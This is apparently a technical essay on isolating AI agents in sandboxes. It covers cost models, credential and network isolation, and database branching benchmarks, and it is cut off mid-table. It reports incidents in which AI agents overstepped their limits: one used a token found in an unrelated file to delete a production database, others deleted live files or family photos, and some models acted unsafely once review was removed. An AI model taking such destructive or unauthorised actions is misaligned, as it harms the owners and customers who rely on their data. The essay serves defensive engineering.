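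Free writing also means that nobody reviews each action, and this may matter more. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) took risky situations that models had handled safely and removed the oversight. The models then acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases (52.3%). The rate ranged from 2 of 10 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8 of 9 for Qwen3 32B. In one scenario, models that had declined to send customers' personal details straight to a marketing agency sent them once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable. The models were partly obeying the user, so the result overstates how much recklessness the missing check alone causes.

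In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), agents rarely broke rules to reach a goal, and making the forbidden shortcut more useful had more effect than raising the stakes. If that holds for destructive errors, an agent's tools may matter more than its belief that mistakes are easy to reverse.

Under the cost model, a sandbox can reduce the expected loss even if agents are much more careless in it. If an agent makes *k* times as many destructive errors in the sandbox as on live data, a sandbox with no overhead still reduces the expected loss as long as *k* is below about 1/*d*, or ten in the example. Wang and colleagues measured a rise by a factor of 1.25. Carelessness in people is more dangerous because it raises *d*. If reviewers assume that anything from the sandbox is safe and miss half the errors, the benefit disappears once the agent becomes twice as error-prone.

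*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) recommends telling the agent that it is in a sandbox, because a small model may otherwise keep retrying a blocked command. This is sensible, but it also tells the agent that its mistakes are easy to undo, and Yan did not test whether that changes its behaviour.

### Objection: the overhead is too high

Yan's prototype copies the agent's working folder before any command that might change it, and restores the copy if the command fails. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per command.

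The test timed only the installation of a Python package in a project folder of about 250 MB, and the prototype duplicated the whole folder. The agent used a tiny model with about 26 million parameters. The percentage also doesn't match the paper's timings of 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. The absolute difference of 1.82 seconds is more useful than a percentage because copying time depends mainly on the size of the folder, not on how long the command runs.

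If a developer whose time costs $100 an hour waits for every command, 1.82 seconds of waiting costs about five cents. With the earlier values of *p*, *r* and *d*, the sandbox is worth its cost when an error on live data would cost more than about $560. The threshold is much lower if the agent works overnight and nobody waits. Systems that copy only changed data can be far faster.

A more serious weakness is that the prototype restores the copy only if a command reports failure, and discards it if the command succeeds. If an agent deletes the wrong folder without triggering an error, the folder is lost for good. In the model's terms, *d* is close to 1 for such errors, so the overhead provides almost no protection against them. Keeping the copy until someone has checked the result would fix this but would use more storage.

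Setting up and maintaining the sandbox costs money too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If that takes $5,000 of an engineer's time, the cost is half a cent per action over a million actions and 50 cents over 10,000. The objection can be right for a small project with cheap data, but it is weak for a company whose agents work every day near a customer database.

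### Objection: approval prompts would do

An approval prompt needs no copy and can stop an error before it happens if the person reading it pays attention. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but real users approve 97% of prompts in Claude Code. People stop reading the prompts because most of the commands are presumably harmless.

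If prompts caught 13.6% of destructive errors, they would reduce the expected loss in the $100,000 example from $10 to $8.64 per action, not counting the interruptions. The sandbox reduces it to about $1, excluding overhead.

The comparison also gives owners reason not to assume that *d* is low. A reviewer as inattentive at promotion as these testers would let 86.4% of errors through, and the sandbox would then be worth only $1.36 per action. Reviewers may do better than that. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual commands, so they seem to pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a long series of small ones.

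An automatic check is a stronger alternative. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier, a model that judges each tool call, to block risky actions. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, which would leave an expected loss of $1.10, almost the same as with the sandbox. Anthropic sells the product, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, so 89% may overstate how well it catches subtler mistakes. Blocking an action also prevents the agent from observing its effects, which a sandbox allows.

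The two can work together. If a classifier checks promoted changes and misses 11% of the errors that human reviewers miss, *d* falls from 0.1 to 0.011, and the expected loss falls to about 11 cents per action. The classifier and the reviewers probably tend to miss the same errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

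## Keeping sandbox writes away from production

In the cost model, errors reach live data only when sandbox changes are promoted. Suppose instead that a fraction *e* of destructive errors hit production directly, without review, because the agent could reach it. In the $100,000 example with a careful review (*d* = 0.1), the expected loss per action is about $1 when *e* is zero and about $1.90 when *e* is 0.1.

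### What the agent can reach

A sandbox is isolated if no sequence of actions available to the agent can change production. To write to a live system, an agent usually needs a route to it, such as a network connection, and a credential that the system accepts. One working combination is enough, so the owner has to block either the route or the credential for every pairing of credential and system. With six credentials and four reachable production systems, there are 24 pairings to rule out.

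The definition refers to sequences because an agent can gain more access as it works. It can search the disk for passwords that nobody gave it. If its account can create access tokens or edit firewall rules, it can already reach whatever those tokens or rules would open up.

The US standards agency NIST has a similar requirement in its catalogue of security controls. According to myctrl.tools' *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments*, which reproduces the text, the separation must prevent activity in the test environment from affecting the operational one. It can be physical or logical, so a test environment may share hardware with production if the logical separation meets that requirement.

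A server accepts or rejects an agent's command by checking the credential. The agent's instructions and the word "test" in a database's name don't affect that check, so they don't change what the agent can reach.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database while doing a routine task in staging, a copy of production where a company tests releases before they go live. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway.

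To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a login. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of PocketOS's services) and did not know it could be used for anything else. But the token gave access to everything in the Railway account, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

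The agent then used Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands, to delete the volume that held the production database. This took a single request, which the API carried out immediately, with no confirmation step. On Railway's dashboard, the same deletion would have waited 48 hours. By Crane's account, the agent's deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored on the volume. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

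When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's identifier. This explanation deserves no more weight than the one Replit's agent gave. But Abdelwahab makes the related point that a person knows "staging" and "production" mean different things even when the API treats them the same, and an agent often doesn't.

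Crane is only partly right to blame Railway for offering no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. In August 2025, Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens, which work in only one environment. Crane is right about operations, though. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, lists account, workspace and project tokens, and none of them is restricted to a task such as managing domains.

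The domains probably belonged to production. If so, the narrowest suitable token was a project token for production, which could probably have deleted the production volume too. A narrower token might therefore not have protected PocketOS, but keeping the token out of any file that a staging agent could read would have prevented the deletion.

### How much data PocketOS got back

Crane wrote in a post on 25 April that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, the newest it could use, and that all later reservations and customer sign-ups were missing. According to the post, Railway still could not say more than 30 hours after the deletion whether it could recover anything more. Many reports of the incident do not cover what happened after that.

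Railway recovered the data that Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes", and Cooper confirmed this. Those 30 minutes began when the two men connected on Sunday, although Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says only that the data was recovered "apparently in full".

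The three-month gap was therefore temporary, and PocketOS most likely got all its data back. The claim of a full recovery comes from Railway, which has an interest in making it, but Crane publicly confirmed the recovery.

Crane also believed that the agent had deleted the backups, but Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable on the dashboard. Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, according to Abdelwahab, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used, but either way PocketOS could not restore the data without Railway's help. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, this was an R3 event, hard to recover from but not permanent.

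Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and to the backups. This is a good change because it makes deletions in production easier to reverse, but it doesn't isolate staging from production. An agent with the same token could still request the deletion, and someone would have to notice within two days to stop it.

### Credentials in files

Coding agents read many files, and an agent searching for one setting can find a password for something else. To prevent this, the sandbox should start with an empty home folder and receive only its own credentials. NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on credentials for software, recommends keeping production secrets in a separate store, with separate people approving access.

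Some set-ups hide the token from the agent by having a program outside the sandbox attach it to each request. The agent then can't leak the token but can still use it, so if the token is valid in production, the sandbox is not isolated from production.

Making credentials short-lived reduces the risk of leaving them in forgotten files. Railway lets programs get access tokens through OAuth, a standard under which the user approves access in a browser, and these tokens expire after an hour. If the token in PocketOS's unrelated file had been one of these, it would probably have expired before the agent found it. But an hour is 400 times as long as the agent needed, so expiry offers little protection against a token in current use. A program can also request a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens, and leaving a refresh token in a file brings the problem back.

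Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk and lets the user choose which projects to share. Abdelwahab claims that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. This seems too strong, since an agent can misuse a permitted tool on a project the user shared by mistake. Railway also advises coding agents on a user's own machine to work through its command-line program, which saves a login session there. Someone who manages production from the same machine should assume that the agent can use that session.

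### Tokens valid in several environments

A credential that its owner deliberately puts in a sandbox can still give access to systems outside it. Suppose a company creates one service account, a login for software instead of a person, and uses it in both staging and production to save time. An agent in staging then has a production credential without having to look for one.

The problem is older than AI agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, has a top ten for machine credentials, or "non-human identities". The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) describes two relevant risks: poor isolation between environments, which lets test credentials work in production, and reuse of one account across several applications. To explain the first, Astrix Security, which sells protection for such credentials, describes an attacker who breaks into a poorly guarded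 test system and uses a shared credential to reach production. An agent can reach production the same way by mistake.

The usual practice is to give each environment its own identity, with permissions only in that environment. On Railway, this means giving the sandbox a project token for its own environment. Putting the sandbox in a separate project does not help if the agent holds a workspace token, which reaches every project in the workspace. Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access.

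A separate workspace is safer, but account tokens also bypass that boundary because they give access to every workspace their owner belongs to. If a developer is a member of both the sandbox and production workspaces, their token works in both. The strongest isolation comes from using a separate account that has never been a member of the production workspace. An agent can't touch live data even with that account's most powerful token.

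### Storage shared with the original

An agent can change production data without a stolen credential if its sandbox copy still leads back to the original. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, and the public evidence is mainly press reports based on it. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* therefore uses the word "allegedly".

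TechRadar's *'I broke something'* gives the developer's version in more detail. The agent was repairing software for analysing stock-options data, with instructions to copy the relevant files, test the repairs on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared out the test copy, it followed the junctions and deleted live files too. It deleted about 55,550 files in total, of which it was meant to delete only about 7,300.

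The deletion also destroyed the file contents and history stored in the project's Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover the files. Reddit commenters blamed the developer for not keeping a copy on a remote server. A remote copy would have limited the loss but not prevented the deletion.

If the account is accurate, the agent was trying to follow its instructions. Everyone involved called the test folder a copy, but it contained a link to the live files. The agent was running on the user's own machine with permission to delete those files, so nothing stopped it when it followed the link.

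Docker, which sells software for running programs in containers, has collected similar cases. In one, from early 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder of family photos going back 15 years, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Davidov had restricted what the agent was allowed to delete, but it still had broad access to the disk.

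Two measures can prevent this. The copy should contain real files instead of links, and the agent should run where it has no permission to write to the originals. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own disk, works well if the owner puts only the copy inside, because a junction to the live folder would then point to a location that does not exist on that disk. A separate user account on the same computer is a simpler option, as long as that account cannot change the live files.

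A sandbox needs its own file storage as well as its own database. A staging application can have a separate database and still save uploaded documents in the same online folder as production. If the agent deletes old test uploads there, it may also delete customers' files. A separate folder is enough only if the sandbox's credential does not give access to the production folder.

### Open network access

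Network rules can stop a write even when the agent has found a working credential. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been offline as intended.

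The standard measure is an outbound allow-list, which lets the sandbox contact a short list of named addresses and blocks everything else. This is better than a list of forbidden addresses because nobody can name every production system and outside service in advance. The network has to enforce the list from outside the sandbox, since an agent with administrator rights inside could otherwise switch it off, perhaps while trying to fix a failed download.

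An allow-list would have stopped the PocketOS deletion only if Railway's API was not on it. Railway uses the same API address for every environment, so an allow-list cannot permit a change to staging and block the same change to production. If the task required any call to Railway, the address had to be open, and only the token's permissions limited what the agent could delete. An allow-list works much better for a database that has a different address in each environment.

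NHI Management Group recommends blocking test systems from calling production APIs unless someone approves and logs an exception. Exceptions are a likely weak point, because a developer may give the sandbox access to the production database for an hour to copy some records and then forget to revoke it.

### Shared accounts at outside services

Many applications depend on outside services to send email, take payments or store files. A sandbox with its own database and a strict network rule can still use the live account at one of these services. An agent that tidies up a mailing list in such a sandbox may unsubscribe real customers.

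When the sandbox and production use the same account, they also share its limits and reputation. If an agent sends thousands of test messages to invented addresses, the email provider may suspend the account, and production can then no longer send receipts, even though the agent altered no production records.

The sandbox should have its own account or project at each service, as with Stripe's newer sandboxes, rather than a test mode inside the live account. Some services don't offer this, so the owner has to block calls to them or replace them with mocks.

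### Testing the boundary

An operator can check the isolation by trying to break it with a write that does no harm:

1. **List the credentials.** Work inside the sandbox, under the agent's own user account. Search every file the agent can read, along with environment settings and saved login sessions. A list of the credentials the operator remembers handing out is not enough, since it would have missed the one at PocketOS.
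2. **Choose a harmless write for each production system.** Adding a row to an empty table created for the test is suitable, as is uploading a blank file that no program reads. Never use a deletion.
3. **Check that the write works.** Perform it once from outside the sandbox with a genuine production credential, then remove the result. Without this step, a typing error in the command could make a leaky sandbox look isolated.
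4. **Try it from inside the sandbox.** Use every credential on every production system that might accept it. Every attempt should fail.
5. **Look in production for the row or file.** The reply alone can mislead. Railway's API answers a forbidden command with status code 200, which normally signals success, and puts the refusal in the body of the reply. A script that reads only the code would report a breach that did not happen. Conversely, a connection that times out can hide a write that went through.

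The fourth step is worth repeating from a machine outside the sandbox's network rules. If a credential fails inside the sandbox but works outside, only a single network setting protects production from it, and the operator should remove the credential.

Shared storage needs a slightly different check because no credential is involved. The operator can put a small marker file in every sandbox folder, following any links, and then search the live folders for the markers. If the developer's account of the September deletion is right, markers placed through the 614 junctions would have appeared among the live files before the agent deleted anything.

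The test can miss permissions that differ by operation. A credential that can't add a record may still be able to delete one, so the operator should also read each credential's permissions. The result is valid only until someone adds a credential or changes a network rule, which is a reason to run the test automatically whenever a sandbox starts.

If any write succeeds, the operator should revoke the credential before the agent starts. On Railway, a deleted API token stops working immediately, but an OAuth access token can remain valid for up to an hour after the user withdraws access.

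## Making copies that are cheap to create and discard

An agent in an isolated sandbox usually works on a copy of the files and data it needs for its task. Making that copy is part of the overhead *s* in the cost model. Yan's prototype took 1.8 seconds per command for a folder of about 250 MB. Copying a 100 GiB database would take minutes, and giving fifty agents a full copy each would require 5,000 GiB of storage.

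Copy-on-write avoids most of the time and storage needed to make a full copy. At first, the copy shares all its data with the original. When someone changes a piece of the data, the system stores a new version of that piece and leaves the shared version unchanged.

### Files

AgentFS, a file system for agents from the database company Turso, is a simple example. According to Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays*, it combines two layers. The base layer is the original folder, which AgentFS only reads. The delta layer starts empty and receives everything the agent writes. The agent sees one ordinary folder, which works as follows:

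- When the agent reads a file, AgentFS looks in the delta layer first and then in the base layer.
- When the agent changes a file from the base layer, AgentFS copies the file to the delta layer and changes the copy. The agent sees this copy from then on.
- When the agent creates a file, AgentFS puts it straight into the delta layer.
- When the agent deletes a file from the base layer, AgentFS adds a small marker (a "whiteout") to the delta layer. The marker hides the file, but the original remains.

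If an agent deletes all the source code, it sees an empty folder, but the owner's files are intact. The agent's changes are stored in the delta layer, a single file that the owner deletes to discard them. A 10 GB project with 1 MB of changes needs only about 1 MB of extra storage.

Layers can also provide snapshots and branches. To take a snapshot, a system freezes the current writable layer and puts a new, empty one on top. To roll back, it removes the layers above the snapshot. To make two branches, it puts two separate writable layers over the same frozen ones, so two agents can start from the same state without seeing each other's changes.

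AgentFS copies a whole file at the first change, however small. This is fine for source code but bad for databases. The widely used database program PostgreSQL keeps tables in files of up to 1 GB by default, so changing one row could copy a gigabyte. Some file systems avoid this by letting copies of a file share individual blocks. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by overwriting 4 KiB in files of up to 1 MiB. The amount written to disk grew in proportion to file size without block sharing, but stayed flat with it.

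### Databases

A database branch is a named, writable copy that shares unchanged pages with the original, so creating one writes only a little bookkeeping data. PostgreSQL pages are 8 KiB each, so if an agent changes rows on 2,000 pages, the branch stores about 16 MiB of new data. Fifty such branches of a 100 GiB database add about 780 MiB, compared with 5,000 GiB for fifty full copies.

In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar difference on a 100 GB table. Their system created a copy-on-write clone in 0.2 seconds, using about 300 KB. A full copy took nearly two minutes and 34 GB, presumably after compression.

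The storage saved depends on how many pages the agent changes. An agent that adds a column and fills it in for every customer rewrites nearly the whole customer table. If that table takes up 20 GiB, doing this in fifty branches adds about 1,000 GiB.

Branches can take up more storage as they age, even if nobody writes to them. When production changes a shared page, the system must keep the old version for as long as a branch needs it. Owners should therefore delete a branch soon after the task ends, especially because a branch of production also copies the personal data in it.

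### Why transactions are not enough

Databases have long been able to undo changes. A transaction is a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all, and a savepoint is a marker inside a transaction that a program can return to. An agent could open a transaction, restructure a table, check the result and roll everything back.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well databases support branching by agents, explains why transactions and savepoints are too limited. Database designers expect transactions to be short. While one is open, the database can't clean up old versions of rows, which becomes a burden if the agent works for hours. Returning to a savepoint discards everything done since, so the agent can't keep two candidate designs and compare them. A transaction also has no lasting name that someone could use to find the agent's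 work the next morning.

Transactions also fail the isolation condition. The agent is connected to the live database with a credential that can write to it, and a single commit command makes all its changes permanent. Even before the commit, its changes can lock rows that customers are trying to update.

Transactions work well for quick trials that the agent always discards. They were the fastest option in BranchBench, and they could run a simulation with 1,000 short-lived branches that neither of the leading branching databases could complete.

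### Three ways to branch a database

**Block-level copying** takes place beneath the database program. Services such as Xata and Tiger Data divide storage into blocks and copy a block when any part of it changes. The database program needs no modification, but the service has to start a new instance of it for every branch. Large blocks also waste space. If the 2,000 changed pages in the earlier example all lie in different 64 KiB blocks, the branch takes up 125 MiB instead of 16 MiB. PostgreSQL 18 can make a similar copy itself if the file system supports block sharing, but only while nobody is connected to the original, which rules out most live databases.

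Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL, makes copies by **reconstructing pages from the write-ahead log**, where a database records each change before applying it to the page. Neon streams this log to separate storage, and a branch is a marked position in it. The branch shares all the log entries before that position and adds its own after it. When an agent reads a page, Neon may have to take an older version and replay later log entries to bring it up to date, so the first read can be slow. Neon also has to keep old log entries while any branch depends on them, and it runs a separate database server, called a compute, for each active branch.

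**Content-addressed trees** let Dolt store data much as Git stores code. Dolt divides tables into chunks and identifies each chunk by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Chunks higher in the tree list the hashes of the chunks below them, so the hash at the root identifies the state of the whole database. Creating a branch takes only a new pointer to a root. When the agent changes a row, Dolt writes new versions of the chunk containing that row and every chunk on the path up to the root. If each chunk had 200 children, a tree with 13.1 million chunks at the bottom would have four levels above them, so Dolt would write five chunks for one small change. This structure also makes branches easy to compare and merge.

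None of these designs protects production if the agent can switch to the original. All of Dolt's branches can share one server, so the agent's login must be restricted to its own branch. DoltHub (2026), which makes Dolt, points out that Dolt has permissions for individual branches, while the alternatives need separate access control and an API or file-system access to manage branches. An agent with that access could repeat the PocketOS deletion if the access extends to production. A program outside the sandbox should create the branch and give the agent a login for that branch only.

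### What BranchBench measured

BranchBench repeatedly creates a branch, changes some data there, runs queries to evaluate the result and sometimes deletes the branch. Its five workloads differ in how many branches they create and what they do in each.

Tree search is the most demanding use of these copies. In a tree search, an agent extends the most promising of many candidate states. For example, it might assign customer orders to different warehouses and keep extending the plans with the lowest shipping costs. Ang and colleagues cite a test of command-line tasks in which tree search raised an agent's success rate from 3.4% to 30.6%.

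No system completed all five workloads within the two-hour limit. Xata and Tiger Data created branches so slowly and ran so unreliably that the benchmark provides little evidence about block-level copying in general. The main comparison is therefore between Neon and Doltgres, the version of Dolt that accepts PostgreSQL commands.

| Workload | Steps | Completed by Neon | Completed by Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
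| Software development | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Reproducing a failure | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | 200 |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

In the tree search, Neon stopped making progress when it reached its limit of 20 live branches. Dolt had no such limit but spent so long on queries that it completed only 170 steps in two hours.

Ang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which systems that branch quickly read 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches deepen, while systems that read quickly take 25 to 1,500 times longer to create and switch branches. These ranges come from comparing Neon with Dolt, so they are weak evidence about other systems. Neon was up to 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and up to 1,500 times slower at switching to one.

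The phrase "as branches deepen" is also doubtful. In a separate test with one active branch, adding more branches did not slow reads on either system. Dolt looked up single rows faster than Neon, since it ran locally and Neon's answers had to cross a network. A shorter workshop paper by Ang, Weldon and colleagues (2026), also titled *BranchBench*, is more precise, attributing the range of 5 to 4,000 to range reads, which fetch a run of neighbouring rows, and joins, which combine rows from several tables. It also acknowledges that comparing a hosted service with a database on the researchers' own server was not like for like.

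Storage use depended heavily on the workload. In the software development workload, where agents add columns and fill them in, Neon used 4.0 GB of extra storage and Dolt used 93.1 MB, though Neon had completed only a quarter of the steps. In the workload that reproduces a failure, Dolt used 63.6 MB and Neon used none, because Dolt keeps the history of deleted branches. Neon's figures are rough because its service updates them only once an hour.

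Most sandbox owners don't need anything like a 1,000-step search. If an agent gets one branch for an hour-long task, waiting a few seconds for it hardly matters, and 20 live branches are enough for a small team. For these owners, Neon's faster queries may matter more than Dolt's faster branching.

### What has changed since

DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the benchmark, says the tests took place in March 2026. DoltHub replied in early June. It accepted that its reads were slow and said most of the slower queries were within a factor of two to five, but saw "no good excuse" for a factor of 4,000.

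Three weeks later, DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) traced the worst results to specific faults. In one test, a query for about 100 neighbouring orders took Doltgres roughly a second, 688 times as long as PostgreSQL, because it was checking all 150,000 rows instead of using an index. After a fix, the query took 1.58 milliseconds, within about 5% of PostgreSQL's time. The join from the simulation went from 206 times slower than PostgreSQL to 18 times slower, mostly because DoltHub improved how Doltgres chooses a method for joining tables.

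Much of the gap in BranchBench was therefore due to poor query planning, not to the tree in which Dolt stores data. A factor of 18 is still large, and DoltHub attributes it partly to less efficient disk reads and a lack of parallel processing. The gap is smaller for more ordinary queries. When Doltgres 1.0 was released in August, DoltHub (2026) reported that Doltgres's average time on a standard set of tests had fallen from 4.4 to 2.6 times PostgreSQL's, about the same as that of MySQL, another popular database. DoltHub does not seem to have published a new result for the 1,000-step search, but Dolt would probably now get further than 170 steps.

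Neon does not seem to have replied. Its limit appears to be as much a policy as a technical constraint, since Neon (2024) described 20 active computes as a default that protects accounts from unintended usage. Neon (2025) also introduced a plan with custom branch limits for platforms such as Replit that create databases for their users. Neon's documentation describes the limit as soft, according to DAPLab, but the researchers reached it even on the highest subscription tier. Neon's *Roadmap*, updated on 28 November 2026, lists no plan to raise it. Even with a higher limit, a search with hundreds of live branches would need hundreds of running servers.

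Newer systems take another approach and create branches from the old row versions that many databases already keep so that transactions can run at the same time. Ang and colleagues knew of no database that did this. By September, *Zeta-Lite* (2026) had described one, a small database for web browsers in which each branch starts from a timestamp in the version history.

Gou and colleagues built Git4Data into the database MatrixOne. Git4Data combines row versions with storage files that never change once written. In their tests, 1,000 agents each created and used a branch within 400 seconds, while Dolt failed to finish the same test in two hours. A 100-step tree search took 36 seconds, compared with 410 seconds on Dolt.

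These results are promising, but most of the researchers work for MatrixOne's maker, and their search was a tenth as long as BranchBench's. They attribute Dolt's slowness to branch operations that take longer on bigger tables. But in BranchBench, Dolt created branches almost instantly, so slow queries may explain more of the difference. With ten times as much data, the 1,000-agent test took only 600 seconds, but the failure workload took about 13 times as long because it rewrites whole tables, which fast branching doesn't speed up.

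### Why files and running programs must go back together

A sandbox often contains more than a database, and rolling back only part of it can leave the parts inconsistent. According to Neon's roadmap, restoring a branch to an earlier point currently reverts the database but not stored files. If an agent has deleted a customer's photo since then, the restored database lists the photo, but the file is gone. Resetting a branch to match its parent now reverts both the database and the files.

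Running programs cause a similar problem because they keep information in memory. Suppose an agent installs a new version of a package and loads it in an open Python session. If the owner rolls back only the files, the old version returns to the disk while the session still uses the new one. Rolling back only the session causes the opposite mismatch. In either case, a test may pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work.

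Many coding agents reset their files with Git but leave programs running. Restarting the programs and repeating every earlier action is more reliable but slow. When Dong and colleagues tried this, a rollback took 14.2 seconds on average. Copying files took only 4% of that time, and the rest was spent restarting the agent, reloading its data and repeating its actions.

In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang and colleagues report early results for Checkpoint-lite, a tool that saves files alone in 66 milliseconds, whatever their size. Saving 1 GB of files and memory takes 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing container tool.

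### How DeltaBox does it

DeltaBox, a sandbox from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, applies copy-on-write to files and memory together. Dong and colleagues found that a coding agent changed about 12% of its memory and only 0.005% of its files in a typical step, so saving the whole state each time mostly meant copying data that had not changed.

For files, DeltaBox uses layers like those described earlier. Linux normally fixes the list of layers when it attaches the file system, and changing the list requires closing every open file. DeltaBox modifies this part of Linux so it can freeze a layer, add a new one or switch to an older set while programs keep running.

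DeltaBox handles memory with a standard operation called a fork, which duplicates a running program. The two programs share their memory until one of them changes part of it. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox forks the agent's program and freezes the duplicate. To roll back, it stops the current program and forks the frozen one, and the new duplicate continues from the checkpoint.

DeltaBox takes a checkpoint only when the agent has finished one action and is waiting for the language model to choose the next, so no program is halfway through writing a file. It makes a checkpoint available for rollback only after saving both the files and the memory. During a rollback, the program receives no new command until both are restored.

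Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with their own installations of E2B and CubeSandbox, two systems that run agents in virtual machines. All three replayed recorded attempts to fix bugs in real software projects.

| System | Mean time per checkpoint | Mean time per rollback |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |

DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds of checkpoint work cause no delay because they pass while the agent is waiting for the model. Over a complete search, saving and restoring took about 42% of the running time with E2B, 46% with CubeSandbox and 1–2% with DeltaBox.

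In the earlier cost example, a developer's time cost $100 an hour. At that rate, waiting 1.07 seconds per action for an E2B checkpoint costs about three cents, and the sandbox is worthwhile if an error on live data would cost more than about $330. DeltaBox nearly eliminates the waiting cost. But if an agent needs only one checkpoint at the start of a long task, DeltaBox saves about a second in total.

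Keeping every frozen program in memory increased DeltaBox's memory use 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can discard some of these programs and restore them from disk instead, which took 9.29 milliseconds on average. It also restores from disk if the agent's program has other threads or child processes running at the checkpoint, as some coding agents do.

DeltaBox also restores less than E2B and CubeSandbox, which save an entire virtual machine. It saves only the agent's programs and one managed folder. If the agent changes a system setting outside that folder, the change survives a rollback and also affects any other branches in the same virtual machine. An owner whose agents often change system settings may be better off with E2B or CubeSandbox, even though they are slower.

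A rollback in DeltaBox does not reverse remote effects either, including writes to a database on another server. If the agent works with such a database, the owner has to branch it at the same moment as each checkpoint and store the branch and checkpoint under one name. After a rollback, the agent's program must also connect to the matching branch, because its old connection may still lead to the abandoned one. Ang and colleagues list this kind of coordination as an open research problem. Coordination would also slow DeltaBox down, since a checkpoint is complete only when the database has finished branching.

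## Filling the sandbox with realistic data that exposes nobody

The easiest way to get realistic data into a sandbox is to branch the production database. The branch is ready within seconds and contains every customer, odd case and old mistake. Ministry of Testing's *Using Personal Data In Test Safely* calls production data the best test data because it covers every combination of user and situation that currently occurs. But the branch also gives the agent every real name, address and diagnosis. Isolation keeps the agent's writes out of production but doesn't stop it from reading this data.

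Most agents run on a model hosted by another company, so whatever an agent reads from a table goes to that company in a prompt. *PriTabICL* (2026), which studies records that organisations put into prompts as examples, therefore counts the model provider among the parties who might try to learn about the people in those records. Deleting the sandbox does not undo this exposure, which lasts longer if the provider trains a model on the prompts. *Tab-MIA* (2025) found that language models memorise tables in their training data well enough for an attacker to tell whether a particular record was there.

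A branch can also contain live secrets. Many applications' ordinary database tables hold access tokens for customers' accounts at other services. An agent that finds one of these tokens may be able to change live data, so the owner has to remove them even if privacy is no concern.

### What makes data realistic

Realistic test data needs at least the schema, meaning the tables, their columns and the type of value each column accepts. Links between tables come next, since every order must belong to an existing customer. Value distributions, or how often each value occurs, matter for an agent that predicts late payments. Volume matters because a command that takes a second on 1,000 rows may lock a table for an hour on 100 million, and because an agent that safely tidies a small test inbox may fail on a full one. Realistic data also includes malformed records, such as those with a birth date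 in 2091 or text in the phone number field, and history from years of use, such as closed accounts and orders in a currency the shop no longer accepts.

Few tasks need test data that is realistic in every respect. An agent that adds a column needs the real schema and a realistic volume of data. An agent that merges duplicate customers needs links between records, malformed records and history, but can do without accurate distributions.

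Unusual records are the hardest to replace because the feature that makes them useful in a test often makes the person recognisable. For example, the record of a 107-year-old patient will reveal that a form accepts only two digits for age, but someone could also easily identify the patient from a local newspaper.

| Method | What it keeps | Whom it can expose |
|---|---|---|
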